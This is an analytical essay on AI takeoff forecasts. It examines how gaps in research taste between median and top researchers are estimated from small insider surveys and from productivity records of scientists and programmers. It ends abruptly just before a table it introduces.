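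In Davidson and Houlden's equation, the rate of progress grows with the square root of research labour, and labour grows with the number of parallel researchers to the power 0.6. Researchers who think 30 times faster would speed up progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5x, and 30 times as many researchers would speed it up by 30^0.3, or 2.8x, for a combined 15x. Surveys and other methods give figures from 5x upwards, and Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2x to 32x with a median of 8x.

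Researcher quality enters the forecast later, as the software improves. They count software as having doubled whenever an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies, so they have to convert gains in researcher quality into an equivalent number of researchers. They expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. This is less extreme than it sounds, because by their equation 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times as fast. By the same equation, AI 2027's survey figure of 6.25x for a company made up entirely of its best people would correspond to about 450 times as many median researchers.

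The conversion affects r, the return to research, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it because better training methods also produce more capable AI. The doubling has two parts:

- A company that doubles its training efficiency can run the resulting model with less compute, which is worth half a doubling of software.
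- The model is also more capable, which is worth N further doublings. Small machine-learning experiments suggest an N of about 1.2, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.

The total is therefore 1.7 or 2.5, and they choose 2. After several other adjustments, their median r is 1.2. If those adjustments stay in proportion, using 1.7 instead of 2 would give an r of 1.0, and using 2.5 would give 1.5. So whether the median case accelerates at all depends partly on how much weight they give to differences between people.

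A separate calculation that leaves out capability still gives an r between 1 and 2. But it omits three of the main estimate's downward adjustments, for slower growth in experiment compute, a fixed scale of hardware, and returns that worsen over time. Those adjustments reduce r by about 70% in the main estimate, and the same reduction here would lower the range to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The acceleration therefore seems to depend on better researchers and not just cheaper ones.

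One of the paper's authors explained the conversion in an online discussion. Suppose that one standard deviation of human ability is as useful as tripling the number of researchers, and that either speeds up progress by 1.5x. He assumes that each further standard deviation gives another 1.5x. He conceded that perhaps no number of average researchers could match a genius, but the method only requires that the first standard deviation give a 1.5x speedup and that each later one give the same.

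He then checked his assumptions against AI 2027's survey. His median parameters implied that ten times as much effective compute makes research 4 times as fast. The survey, combined with an estimate of how much compute separates a weaker human expert from a better one, gave only 1.5x. A commenter pointed out that he should have entered the gap as 6.25x, not 2.5x. He agreed, and the correction raised the result to 2.2x, still well below 4x. He thought he might have given too much weight to gains in capability.

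Each input is right for a different starting point. The 2.5x applies when AI replaces today's company, where some of the best people already work. Once AI does all the research, all the researchers are copies with the same ability, so improving the AI from median level to the top improves every one of them and is worth the full 6.25x.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) contrasts its method with Davidson and Houlden's, which relies mainly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given performance. The group considers the quality of research taste more useful to model because it expects taste to drive any software explosion. The two methods are more similar than this contrast suggests, because efficiency trends need a conversion for quality before they can be used to estimate acceleration.

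Davidson and Houlden also use the gap between the median and top human expert to estimate how far AI researchers could surpass humans. They cite an estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute would bring AI researchers about three times as far above the top expert as the top expert is above the median. This cubes the multiplier for one gap, along with any error in it. If one gap multiplies research quality by 1.5, three multiply it by 3.4. If one gap multiplies it by 3.7, three multiply it by about 50.

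### Ideas that ordinary researchers can't reach

A fixed ratio between the best researcher and the median implies that they find the same kinds of improvements at different rates. The best researcher may instead find things the median one never would. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach the whole tree, but an AI agent can reach only the lower part, which holds a fraction h of the apples. The fraction still on the tree is:

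h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find unpicked apples. Suppose that h is 0.6, r_H is 1 and r_A is 3, so agents pick three times as fast as people for the same money. Starting from a full tree, agents pick 57% of the apples with the first unit of spending and less than 3% more with the second. People pick 63% with the first unit and another 23% with the second. In Cunningham and Shetty's terms, one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans.

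The equation also applies if median researchers replace the agents and the best researchers replace the humans. The median-to-top gap then has no single value, because median researchers may be nearly as useful as the best while low-hanging fruit is plentiful and almost useless once it is gone. Even if they pick all the fruit they can reach, the effect is the same as ln(1/(1 − h))/r_H units of extra effort by the best researchers. With an h of 0.9 and the same r_H, that is 2.3 units, however many median researchers the company hires.

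Epoch AI infers from this model that the marginal value of researchers of equal quality falls exponentially. That holds for apples, but not necessarily for progress. Cunningham and Shetty show that the model can match the Jones law of motion if later apples are worth more. Effort by someone who can reach the whole tree then has the usual constant elasticity, meaning that each extra 1% of cumulative effort brings the same percentage gain. Only effort with a limited reach hits a ceiling. The parameter β already includes the ordinary decline, so a modeller who added it again would count it twice.

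The wall matters most for AI that is better than any human. Such an AI would reach a part of the tree that nobody has picked, so its first gains might be larger than differences between humans suggest. The defender of Davidson and Houlden's conversion found this argument plausible, and guessed that the very best researcher might speed up progress as much relative to the tenth best as relative to the median. But the AI might soon pick that part bare too. In Cunningham and Shetty's version with self-improvement, progress sustains itself only if the apples just above the AI's reach are dense enough that each harvest raises the next model's reach by more than the last one did.

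Their best illustration is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One idea from a human researcher, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each. This is decent evidence that AI agents in early 2026 were less able than the best people to find large improvements, but it doesn't measure the gap between people. Humans also set records with shallow changes, such as lowering one setting from 30 to 15.

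A larger problem is that the model assumes researchers search at random among the apples they can reach, while research taste is the ability to do better than that. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people direct their attention and aren't sure how much this would change their results. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that the value of insight depends on whether good ideas follow a pattern. If every idea's value is an independent random draw, nobody can choose better than chance, and progress depends only on how many ideas people can test. A large and lasting gap in taste is therefore possible only if there is a pattern to learn.

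*Pseudocode for the model*, the notes for an earlier takeoff simulation, models taste as a search through candidate experiments. A team with a taste of T draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the largest expected gain for the work involved. All ten teams have the same taste, and the notes list varying it as future work.

Taste of this kind has diminishing returns. If the value of experiments is lognormal with a σ of 1, the best of 10 is typically worth about 4.5 times the median experiment, the best of 100 about 12 times, and the best of 1,000 about 24 times. Going from 10 candidates to 100 multiplies the value by 2.6, but going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 2.1. If real taste works like this, extrapolating a curve fitted to human researchers will overstate the gains from taste far above the human level.

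### Copies that share blind spots

Replacing a research staff with copies of its best researcher would reduce its diversity, while raising everyone to that researcher's level would not. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this distinction in AI 2027 and guess that the lost diversity halves the pace of research. They already require a superhuman AI researcher to match top people with complementary skills, so the loss comes from blind spots rather than missing specialties.

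The discount for lost diversity cancels most of the gain from quality. A 2.5x gain multiplied by a loss of about one half leaves roughly 1.2x, so nearly all of the estimated 25x comes from speed and numbers. At the pessimistic end of the range, where lost diversity cuts progress to a quarter, a company would do better to copy its whole staff than its best researcher. Only one of the two closely matching estimates includes the discount. Applying it to the other would cut that estimate from 24x to about 12x.

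More copies can't fully make up for shared blind spots. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average judgement of n copies is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. However many copies there are, they can't do better than ten independent judges if ρ is 0.1, or two if ρ is 0.5.

A company could reduce the correlation by using several different models or training copies on different material. Human researchers aren't independent judges either, because they read the same papers and follow the same fashions. The discount should depend on how much more alike the copies are than the people they replace. A factor of one half is a guess, but no other value is clearly better.

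### Reasons to leave inequality out

A model that includes research taste has to specify how much taste varies among human researchers, where AI starts in that range, how fast it improves, a ceiling and an aggregation rule. The evidence on human variation comes mostly from surveys of about ten people. METR defends its simpler model, which has no separate taste term, by arguing that complex models are more prone to overfitting and more sensitive to their assumptions. It cites a parameter in the AI Futures Model for whether AI's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, which can move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

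Unequal productivity can also be mistaken for diminishing returns to research effort. If a company triples its staff and the newcomers are on average half as productive as existing staff, its true effort doubles. A modeller who counts heads sees three times the staff produce twice the progress and concludes that λ is ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63, even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work. That is close to the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use for parallel researchers.

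AI copies don't get weaker as a company adds more of them. If weaker hires explain part of a low λ, a model that applies the same λ to AI will underestimate how much the copies contribute. Adding a separate term for researcher quality without raising λ would count the effect of weaker hires twice.

These are good reasons to leave taste out of a forecast of when AI will automate research. Under the averaging rule, AI below the human median barely changes a laboratory's taste, so omitting taste has little effect on the forecast. The reasons are weaker once AI has passed the best humans. Kwa's summary of the AI Futures Model lists the human taste spread among the inputs that could extend the time from automated coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. A model without a taste term still contains an assumption about that spread, because it either sets the gain from better researchers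 to zero or includes it in r. A model with a taste term also requires an estimate of how much of a laboratory's research its best people already direct, and the only one these forecasters offer is Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess of half the benefit.

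## Surveys of AI researchers on the gap between median and best

Almost all the direct evidence for the taste gap in these forecasts comes from two small surveys, one of eight people and one of twelve. Respondents gave their opinions of how much better the best researchers are than the median, and nobody checked those opinions against what the researchers had produced.

### Eight friends at two companies

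Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By their own paraphrase, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people than if everyone were as good as its median. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 4x before seeing any answers. The median answer from the eight respondents was 6.25x, or 3.25x for experiment selection alone.

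Experiment selection, as they define it, covers coming up with ideas, prioritising them and interpreting results, so it is close to research taste. Dividing the overall 6.25x gap by the 3.25x for experiment selection leaves a factor of 1.9 for everything else, mostly engineering. On a log scale, taste would then account for nearly two thirds of the gap. This split is unreliable because people tend to give larger numbers when they estimate the parts of an effect separately. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, whose interviews AI 2027 also uses, five researchers gave separate estimates that combined to nearly three times their direct estimates. The 3.25x may therefore be too high relative to the 6.25x.

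Friends often share opinions, so the responses could have reflected Kokotajlo and Lifland's own view. Still, the respondents' estimates were well above the 4x guess. The difference hardly matters for AI 2027, where a 4x gap would have lowered the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier only from 25x to about 20x.

The forecast uses 2.5x rather than 6.25x for the overall gap because it places a real company halfway between the two imaginary ones on a log scale, the natural scale for ratios. Halfway on a linear scale would put the real company at 3.6 times the all-median one and leave a gain of only 1.7x. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the 2.5x a 90% interval of 1.25x to 5x. If the 6.25x is right, a real company already gets nearly 90% of the benefit of its best people in log terms at the low end of that interval, and about 12% at the high end.

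### Twelve people and the shape of the curve

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines the gap more narrowly, as the ratio of top to median researchers' value per selected experiment. This definition excludes coding speed.

The survey of 12 people gives evidence about the shape of the distribution as well as its width. Lifland calculated the gain in taste per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top, and divided it by the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. The median ratio was 1.01 for a pool of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a pool of 100, so the typical response implied about the same gain per standard deviation over both ranges.

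Under a lognormal, the logarithm of taste rises in a straight line, so the ratio should be exactly 1. A natural way to calculate it is:

ratio = [ln(T_top / T_90) / (z_top − 1.28)] / [ln(T_top) / z_top]

T_90 and T_top are research taste at the 90th percentile and at the top, relative to the median. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, and the top researcher is z_top standard deviations above the median. A ratio above 1 means the curve steepens near the top, and a ratio below 1 means it flattens.

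All three curves in the table put the best of 1,000 researchers at 3.7 times the median. The last column extends each curve to three times as many standard deviations above the median as that researcher, which is where the AI Futures Model places its superintelligent AI researcher.

| Shape | Taste at the 90th percentile | Ratio | Taste three times as far up as the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.4 | 1.27 | about 14,000 |
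| Lognormal | 1.7 | 1.00 | 51 |
| Normal | 2.1 | 0.73 | 9 |

A ratio of 1.01 favours the lognormal, but only if respondents can reliably tell whether a 90th-percentile researcher has 1.7 times the median taste, rather than 1.4 or 2.1 times. They probably cannot judge colleagues that finely, and the three curves give very different results once a modeller extends them beyond the human range.

Lifland reported 0.95 for a pool of 100, but the formula above gives about 1.3 if the answers are the same ones that give 1.01 for a pool of 1,000. This is because the best of 100 researchers is only 2.3 standard deviations above the median, compared with 3.1 for the best of 1,000. He presumably calculated the ratio differently. With this formula, the pool size that respondents had in mind changes the result as much as switching from a lognormal to a power law does.

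### Forecasts of what follows if AI matches top researchers

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions. The respondents estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Progress would meet this threshold if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

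| Condition | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The experts hardly changed their forecast when told to assume that AI could outperform people on month-long projects. But they considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Both groups expected to learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

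These probabilities look low compared with the AI 2027 forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute. If that half doesn't speed up, software progress would have to become five times as fast to triple the total. Their superhuman AI researcher is supposed to make it 25 times as fast. Part of the disagreement could be about timing, though. An AI that matched top researchers at the end of 2027 would have only a year left to produce most of six years' progress.

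The pilot provides very little evidence about the median-to-top gap, because its questions don't compare top researchers with median ones. A forecaster who thinks all researchers are equally good could still expect a threefold acceleration, since a company could run many fast copies of its AI. Another might think the best researchers are 20 times as good as the median and still expect no acceleration, because there wouldn't be enough chips for experiments. If METR had also asked for forecasts in which AI matched only median researchers, comparing them with the original forecasts would have shown how much acceleration respondents attributed to the gap.

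METR presents the results as only suggestive. The participants disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions, and three of the eight experts had neither a relevant graduate degree nor research experience in machine learning.

### Small samples of similar people

Even a random sample of eight would leave a lot of uncertainty. If individual answers typically differ from the middle of the distribution by a factor of two, the 95% range around a median of 6.25x would run from about 3.6x to 11x, and the range around 3.25x from about 1.9x to 5.7x. The second range includes both the AI Futures Model's 3.7 and the 5.3 at which its median case would have a taste-only singularity. The typical difference may be larger than a factor of two, since Forethought's five interviewees gave estimates from 1.5x to 20x of how much 30 fast copies of every colleague would speed up AI progress.

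Friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland aren't a random sample either. They are probably more likely than the average employee to think that individual insight drives AI progress, and surveying more of them wouldn't remove that bias.

Much larger surveys are possible. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the views, given in 2024, of people who had published at top AI venues on the pace and consequences of AI progress. A similar survey could easily include a version of the 3.25x question, although most academics have never seen how a frontier company chooses its experiments.

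A large sample also wouldn't fix a badly worded question. The earlier 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. These milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording.

### A company nobody has seen

No company has ever employed only its best researchers, so the eight respondents had to imagine both sides of the comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland later describe the result as comparing a company made up only of copies of the median researcher with one made up only of copies of the best, given a fixed compute budget, but their paraphrase of the original question mentions neither copies nor compute. AI 2027 applies a separate discount for lost diversity, so if respondents had already allowed for the blind spots that copies share, it counts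 them twice.

The unit is ambiguous too. In one passage, Kokotajlo and Lifland take ten times better taste to mean needing a tenth of the resources to make the same progress, but they asked the eight respondents about speed. If a tenth of the compute leaves researchers at 40% of their usual pace, as the forecast assumes, someone who makes progress 3.25 times as fast as the median researcher could match the median researcher's pace with about a nineteenth of the compute. Two respondents thinking of the same colleague could therefore correctly give different answers, about 3 if they compared speed and about 19 if they compared compute.

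There is some evidence that respondents did confuse such quantities. On the same form, five people estimated how much AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress at their company, and their answers ranged from about 1.05x to 2x. Lifland thought at least two respondents hadn't understood the difference between faster labour and faster overall progress. Anyone who made that mistake on the main question would have overstated the gap, because experiments take time however good the staff are.

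*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a METR study in which participants systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. Since people misjudge even their own productivity, their estimates for a whole imaginary company are unlikely to be more accurate.

### Credit, luck and access to chips

Respondents judge who is good mostly from results, which are partly luck. Suppose 100 equally good researchers each run 50 experiments in a year, and each experiment has a 4% chance of success. The median researcher has two successes, but the luckiest usually has at least six. Colleagues who judged only by results would conclude that the best researcher is about three times as good as the median, close to the survey's 3.25x, even though all 100 are equally able. Colleagues also see how someone reasons and remember more than one year's results, so luck probably explains only part of the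 gap they report.

Seniority and compute can also make a researcher's taste look better than it is. A researcher with average taste and three times as many chips could run about three times as many experiments and have three times as many successes. A team leader may also get public credit for a junior colleague's idea. Once someone has a reputation, the company is more likely to give them chips and staff, and their results then seem to confirm the reputation.

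Pay may also influence the answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give salary differences as one of their reasons for believing in a large gap, along with the survey and their conversations with researchers. Epoch AI, by contrast, calls the idea that some researchers are simply far better than others the "naive explanation" of unequal pay. If respondents judged colleagues partly by what they earned, the survey results and salary differences are not independent evidence of a large gap.

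Some errors instead make the gap look smaller than it is. A researcher with excellent taste may save a company months by talking colleagues out of a bad project, but survey respondents are unlikely to remember an experiment that never ran. On balance, the errors seem more likely to inflate the gap than to hide it, but nobody knows by how much. The surveys are reasonable evidence that some insiders think the best researchers are several times as good as the median. They are too weak to distinguish a 2x gap from a 6x gap, and the forecasts are most sensitive within that range.

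### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would start from work that respondents know well. Forethought's interviewers began by asking each researcher about a past project that had lasted at least a month. A survey on taste could do the same, then ask what would have happened if a particular colleague had chosen the experiments, with the same chips, engineers and deadline. It should also specify that colleague's rank and the size of the group, such as tenth out of 100, because "the best" means something different in a team of 20 and a company of 2,000.

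The answers would be easier to compare if respondents gave them in compute, for example by estimating how many more chips the median researcher would have needed to get an equally useful result. This would also keep their attention on the value of the work. In a report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) had the impression that respondents commonly think about speed, and it expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value. For instance, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. Respondents could similarly overrate a colleague who produces many results that don't matter.

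A survey probably needs at least two questions about taste. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing what problem to work on) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). A leader can choose the problem for hundreds of people but can't design every experiment, so a company with excellent leaders might still gain a lot if AI improved everyone's tactical taste.

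Respondents could also estimate what share of last quarter's experiment compute went to projects chosen by their company's top few researchers, which would replace the guess behind the 2.5x. Surveyors could check some of those answers against company records. They should draw names at random from staff lists at several companies, include junior staff as well as leaders, and publish each respondent's answer so that modellers can use the spread of opinion as well as the median.

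## How unequally scientists and programmers produce

Surveys of the taste gap rely on a few people's opinions, but records of what scientists and programmers have produced cover hundreds of thousands of people, and the oldest date back a century. These records clearly show that output is very unequal. But output depends on luck, colleagues, money and time as well as ability, so people whose output differs greatly may differ much less in ability.

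### Counting papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemists over a decade and the contributions of 1,325 physicists listed in a history of their field. In both groups, the number of people with n contributions was roughly proportional to 1/n². By this formula, 61% of authors have one paper, 15% have two and 7% have three.

This is an extreme power law. Taken literally, it implies that an author at the top 1 in 1,000 has about 600 papers, while the median author has one. But the count includes both students who published once and left the field and professors who published all decade, so much of the gap comes from differences in time spent on research.

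William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, made a fairer comparison in 1957 by looking at people who all had research jobs. He found that publication rates among the staff of laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven were close to lognormal. To publish, he argued, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and make the changes reviewers want. Failure at any step ruins the paper, so the eight skills multiply. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight is 1.5^8, or about 26, times as productive.

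Shockley's argument also explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution.

Eight independent skills would each have to vary by only about 16% per standard deviation to produce the AI Futures Model's spread of 0.42. If people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two skills, the same 16% variation produces a spread of 0.74. A researcher at the top 1 in 1,000 would then be about 10 times as productive as the median researcher, instead of 3.7 times.

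Because the skills multiply, a severe weakness in one also cancels much of the gain from strength in the others. An AI that was 50% better than the median scientist at seven of the skills, but only a tenth as good as the median at finding problems, would be 1.7 times as productive.

### The dispute over power laws

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, found that a power law fitted performance better than a normal curve in 186 of 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, which covered 633,263 people. They fitted both curves to each sample and compared the errors. Personnel researchers had long assumed that job performance follows a normal curve.

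The study measured researchers' output by counting their papers in the top five journals of each of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. If output in agriculture followed a normal curve, about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have had ten or more papers, but 460 did.

These results rule out the bell curve but little else. O'Boyle and Aguinis didn't test a lognormal, which can also have a long upper tail. Later researchers have treated departure from normality as a matter of degree, which is more useful than asking which of two poor fits is better.

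O'Boyle and Aguinis's sample also leaves out everyone with no papers in the chosen journals. This alone makes a bell curve impossible. The 3,597 computer scientists in the sample had a mean of 1.45 papers and a standard deviation of 1.11. If all computer scientists were equally productive and chance decided who got into the five journals, each would need to average about 0.8 papers over the period to match that mean. Among those with at least one paper, 65% would then have exactly one, and the standard deviation would be 0.71. So equal researchers would also produce a very lopsided distribution, and luck could account for about 40% of the observed variance. The rest must come from real differences between people or their circumstances.

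Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) objected more broadly, in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, that the extreme skew may come from the choice of performance measures. They proposed seven criteria for a suitable measure, including that it should reflect people's behaviour and combine many different behaviours. Journal papers and Grammy nominations are rare results, and other people decide who gets them. The objection matters less for takeoff forecasts than for personnel psychology, because forecasters care about results. But they need results that track research progress, and a count that treats every paper as equal barely tracks it.

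The study is a poor guide to AI researchers. It has categories for computer science and robotics but none for AI, and it counts only journal papers, while AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. Leading AI companies also keep some of their most valuable work secret. Subject to those limits, a power law with the computer scientists' mean would give the author at the top 1 in 1,000 about 26 papers, compared with one for the median author.

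### Luck and a stable personal factor

Citations at least distinguish important papers from forgettable ones. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists with publication records spanning at least 20 years. It measured each paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years, and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers.

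But the size of the success was not random. If all papers came from the same distribution, a physicist's best paper would depend only on how many papers they wrote. In fact, physicists whose other papers did well also had more successful best papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's citations as:

c = Q · p

Here p is a project's luck, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a fixed multiplier for each physicist. Both are lognormal. On a log scale, luck has a variance of 0.93 and Q a variance of 0.21, so Q accounts for only 18% of the variation in citations between papers.

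The standard deviation of log Q is 0.46, slightly more than the AI Futures Model's 0.42 for research taste. With that spread, a physicist at the top 1 in 1,000 has a Q 4.1 times the median. Q is the output measure that most resembles taste as the AI Futures Project defines it, because it is value per paper rather than the total value of a career. Physicists with a high Q also tend to write slightly more papers. When Q is multiplied by the number of papers, the standard deviation of the log rises to 0.85, and the top 1 in 1,000 is about 14 times the median.

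Q seems to work as a fixed multiplier. In the model, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best of them to get about 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 can expect 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's, a gain of roughly a fifth for each. This somewhat supports takeoff models that multiply taste by the number of experiments, since extra volume helps weak and strong researchers in about the same proportion.

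Q also stays stable. For 95% of the physicists with at least 50 papers, chance could explain the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) extends the same split between luck and a personal factor to films, songs and books. But careers do have good patches. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) combines the two parts of the Q model into one that lets a person's typical impact change over time. A company that hires someone during a streak may be paying for a level of impact that won't last.

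### Whether Q measures ability

Sinatra and colleagues admit that their mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a physicist's education or institution. They also checked several other possible explanations for Q, including career length and collaborators, and found no simple one.

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation for unequal citation counts that doesn't depend on differences in talent. Statistical studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A paper that already has many citations therefore gets more, whatever its merits. The simplest copying model contradicts Sinatra and colleagues' findings, but a modified version could reproduce them.

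Software gives an independent test, because programmers choose which packages to build on and have to live with the results. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, reconstructed careers from a decade of public records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured a project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it, directly or through one intermediary. They then calculated the correlation between the impacts of two projects k steps apart in someone's career and fitted:

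r(k) = A + B · ρ^k

The second term captures correlation that fades as projects get further apart, as happens when one success temporarily helps the next. A measures the effect of a lasting personal factor, which keeps even distant projects correlated. In the main analysis of about 14,000 careers, A was 0.25, so the personal factor explained a quarter of the variance in impact, slightly more than the 18% for physics papers.

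It is unclear how much of the persistence is permanent. In the main analysis, the personal factor accounted for about a fifth of the correlation between successive projects, and momentum accounted for the rest. But the dependency records have a gap from 2020 to 2022, and excluding measurements that cross it raised the personal share to 35% in one half of the data and 100% in the other.

Ibrahim and Zaki interpret the personal factor as position rather than skill, because it also includes visibility and the reputation of earlier work. Their measure of it depends on how they divide credit. The median value of A was 0.24 when they divided credit in proportion to each person's code contributions, but 0.12 when they divided it equally among a project's main contributors.

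They also looked for a change after ChatGPT appeared, since coding assistants might have helped weaker programmers catch up or let the strongest pull further ahead. After adjusting for ageing, A rose by 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.23. The interval is far too wide to rule out either possibility, and they couldn't observe who used AI.

### The 10x programmer

The belief that the best programmers are ten times as good as others goes back to an experiment on whether programmers worked faster with direct access to a computer. *An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance Under On-Line and Off-Line Conditions* (Grant and Sackman, 1967) describes how 12 programmers, in two groups of six, wrote and debugged two programs, one with direct access and one without. Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported the work again in 1968, along with a second experiment, in *Exploratory Experimental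 Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*. They thought the "striking individual differences" might be the most important practical finding.

The most famous figure is a 28 to 1 ratio in debugging time. A typical retelling, Cantara's *productivity factor is 5-10 fold among developers*, gives ratios of about 20 to 1 for coding time, 25 to 1 for debugging time, 10 to 1 for the speed of the finished program and 5 to 1 for its size.

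These ratios compare the best programmer with the worst. If the spread is symmetric on a log scale, a ratio of 10 to 1 means the best programmer is only about three times as fast as the median one, and a ratio of 28 to 1 means the best is about five times as fast.

The ratio of best to worst also grows with the size of the group. With a lognormal spread of 0.42, the best of 12 people would typically be about 4 times as good as the worst, and the best of 1,000 about 15 times. A 28-to-1 ratio among 12 people implies a spread of about 1.0, which would make a top 1-in-1,000 programmer 24 times as good as the median.

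The 28 to 1 ratio is almost certainly too high. It pools people who had direct access to the computer with people who didn't, so it includes the effect of that access, and the programmers didn't all use the same programming language. Separating the two conditions leaves six people in each group, far too few to estimate the extremes. Each person also did each task only once, so an obscure bug could make a good programmer look terrible. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, Lampson complained in 1967 that Grant and Sackman hadn't considered what their numbers meant.

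A better estimate of programming speed would still be of limited use here, because debugging is implementation rather than research taste.

### Very unequal fields

The largest inequalities come from fields where success leads to more success. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reviewed research on performance across fields. The top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator make up more than two thirds of the group's total value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list over 25 times as long as the median author. Fitting a lognormal to each gives a spread of about 3.0 for the companies and 1.2 for the authors.

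Loose wording can make such comparisons misleading. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, begins with the common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90%. If this means that the average scientist in the top 10% gets five times as many as the average scientist in the rest, a lognormal has a spread of 0.92, close to the 0.85 for physicists' careers. If it means that the top 10% combined get five times as many as everyone else combined, the spread is 2.25. The top scientist in 1,000 would have 17 times the median number of citations in the first case and about 1,000 times in the second.

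Todd thinks the differences are important but often overstated. He and Daniel wanted to know how much people differ in predictable ways. This is also what matters for takeoff, because an AI that copies a researcher would copy their skill but not the luck that made one of their papers famous.

### From output to ability

The Q model can help estimate how much luck exaggerates a gap in citations. A physics paper at the top 1 in 1,000 has about 27 times as many citations as the median paper. Since Q accounts for 18% of the variance, the typical physicist who writes such a paper has a Q only 1.8 times the median. The paper is even weaker evidence of a high Q if it is the best of a long career. An average over 20 papers is much more reliable, because Q explains about 82% of its variance.

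More papers don't remove the effect of cumulative advantage, in which early success attracts the money and attention that produce later success. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), cited by Ibrahim and Zaki, compared scientists who narrowly won a research grant with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should have been about equally good, yet the winners later received more than twice as much further funding. Such a difference can last a whole career and look exactly like a stable personal factor. If half the variance in log Q came from these advantages, the spread in ability would be 0.32 and the gap would be 2.7 times.

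Team size has a similar effect. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author full credit for a paper, so a professor who signs every paper from a team of 20 counts as 20 times as productive as someone equally good who works alone. Sinatra and colleagues addressed this by repeating their analysis with credit divided among co-authors, and the Q model still fitted after small changes to its parameters.

Hiring also narrows the gap, because a leading AI company doesn't employ a random sample of researchers, and cutting off the lower end of a lognormal brings the median closer to the top. Suppose a company hires the top 1% of a field in which log ability has a spread of 0.46. The table shows how much better its top 1-in-1,000 researcher would be than its median researcher.

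| How the company chooses its staff | Top researcher relative to the company's median |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.1 |
| By the citations of one paper | 3.7 |
| By the average of 20 papers | 2.4 |
| By true ability | 2.2 |

So the better a company is at hiring, the more equal its researchers are, and the less it would gain by copying its best one. Under a power law, though, cutting off the lower end leaves the same curve on a larger scale, so a company made up of the top 1% would be as unequal as the whole field. Sinatra and colleagues' physicists had all spent at least 20 years in science, but this requirement was only weakly selective, because early citations had only a slight effect on how long people stayed.

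### Output per unit of compute

Forecasters could justify almost any gap if they treated each record as a measure of ability. For comparison, the first row gives the AI Futures Model's figure for taste.

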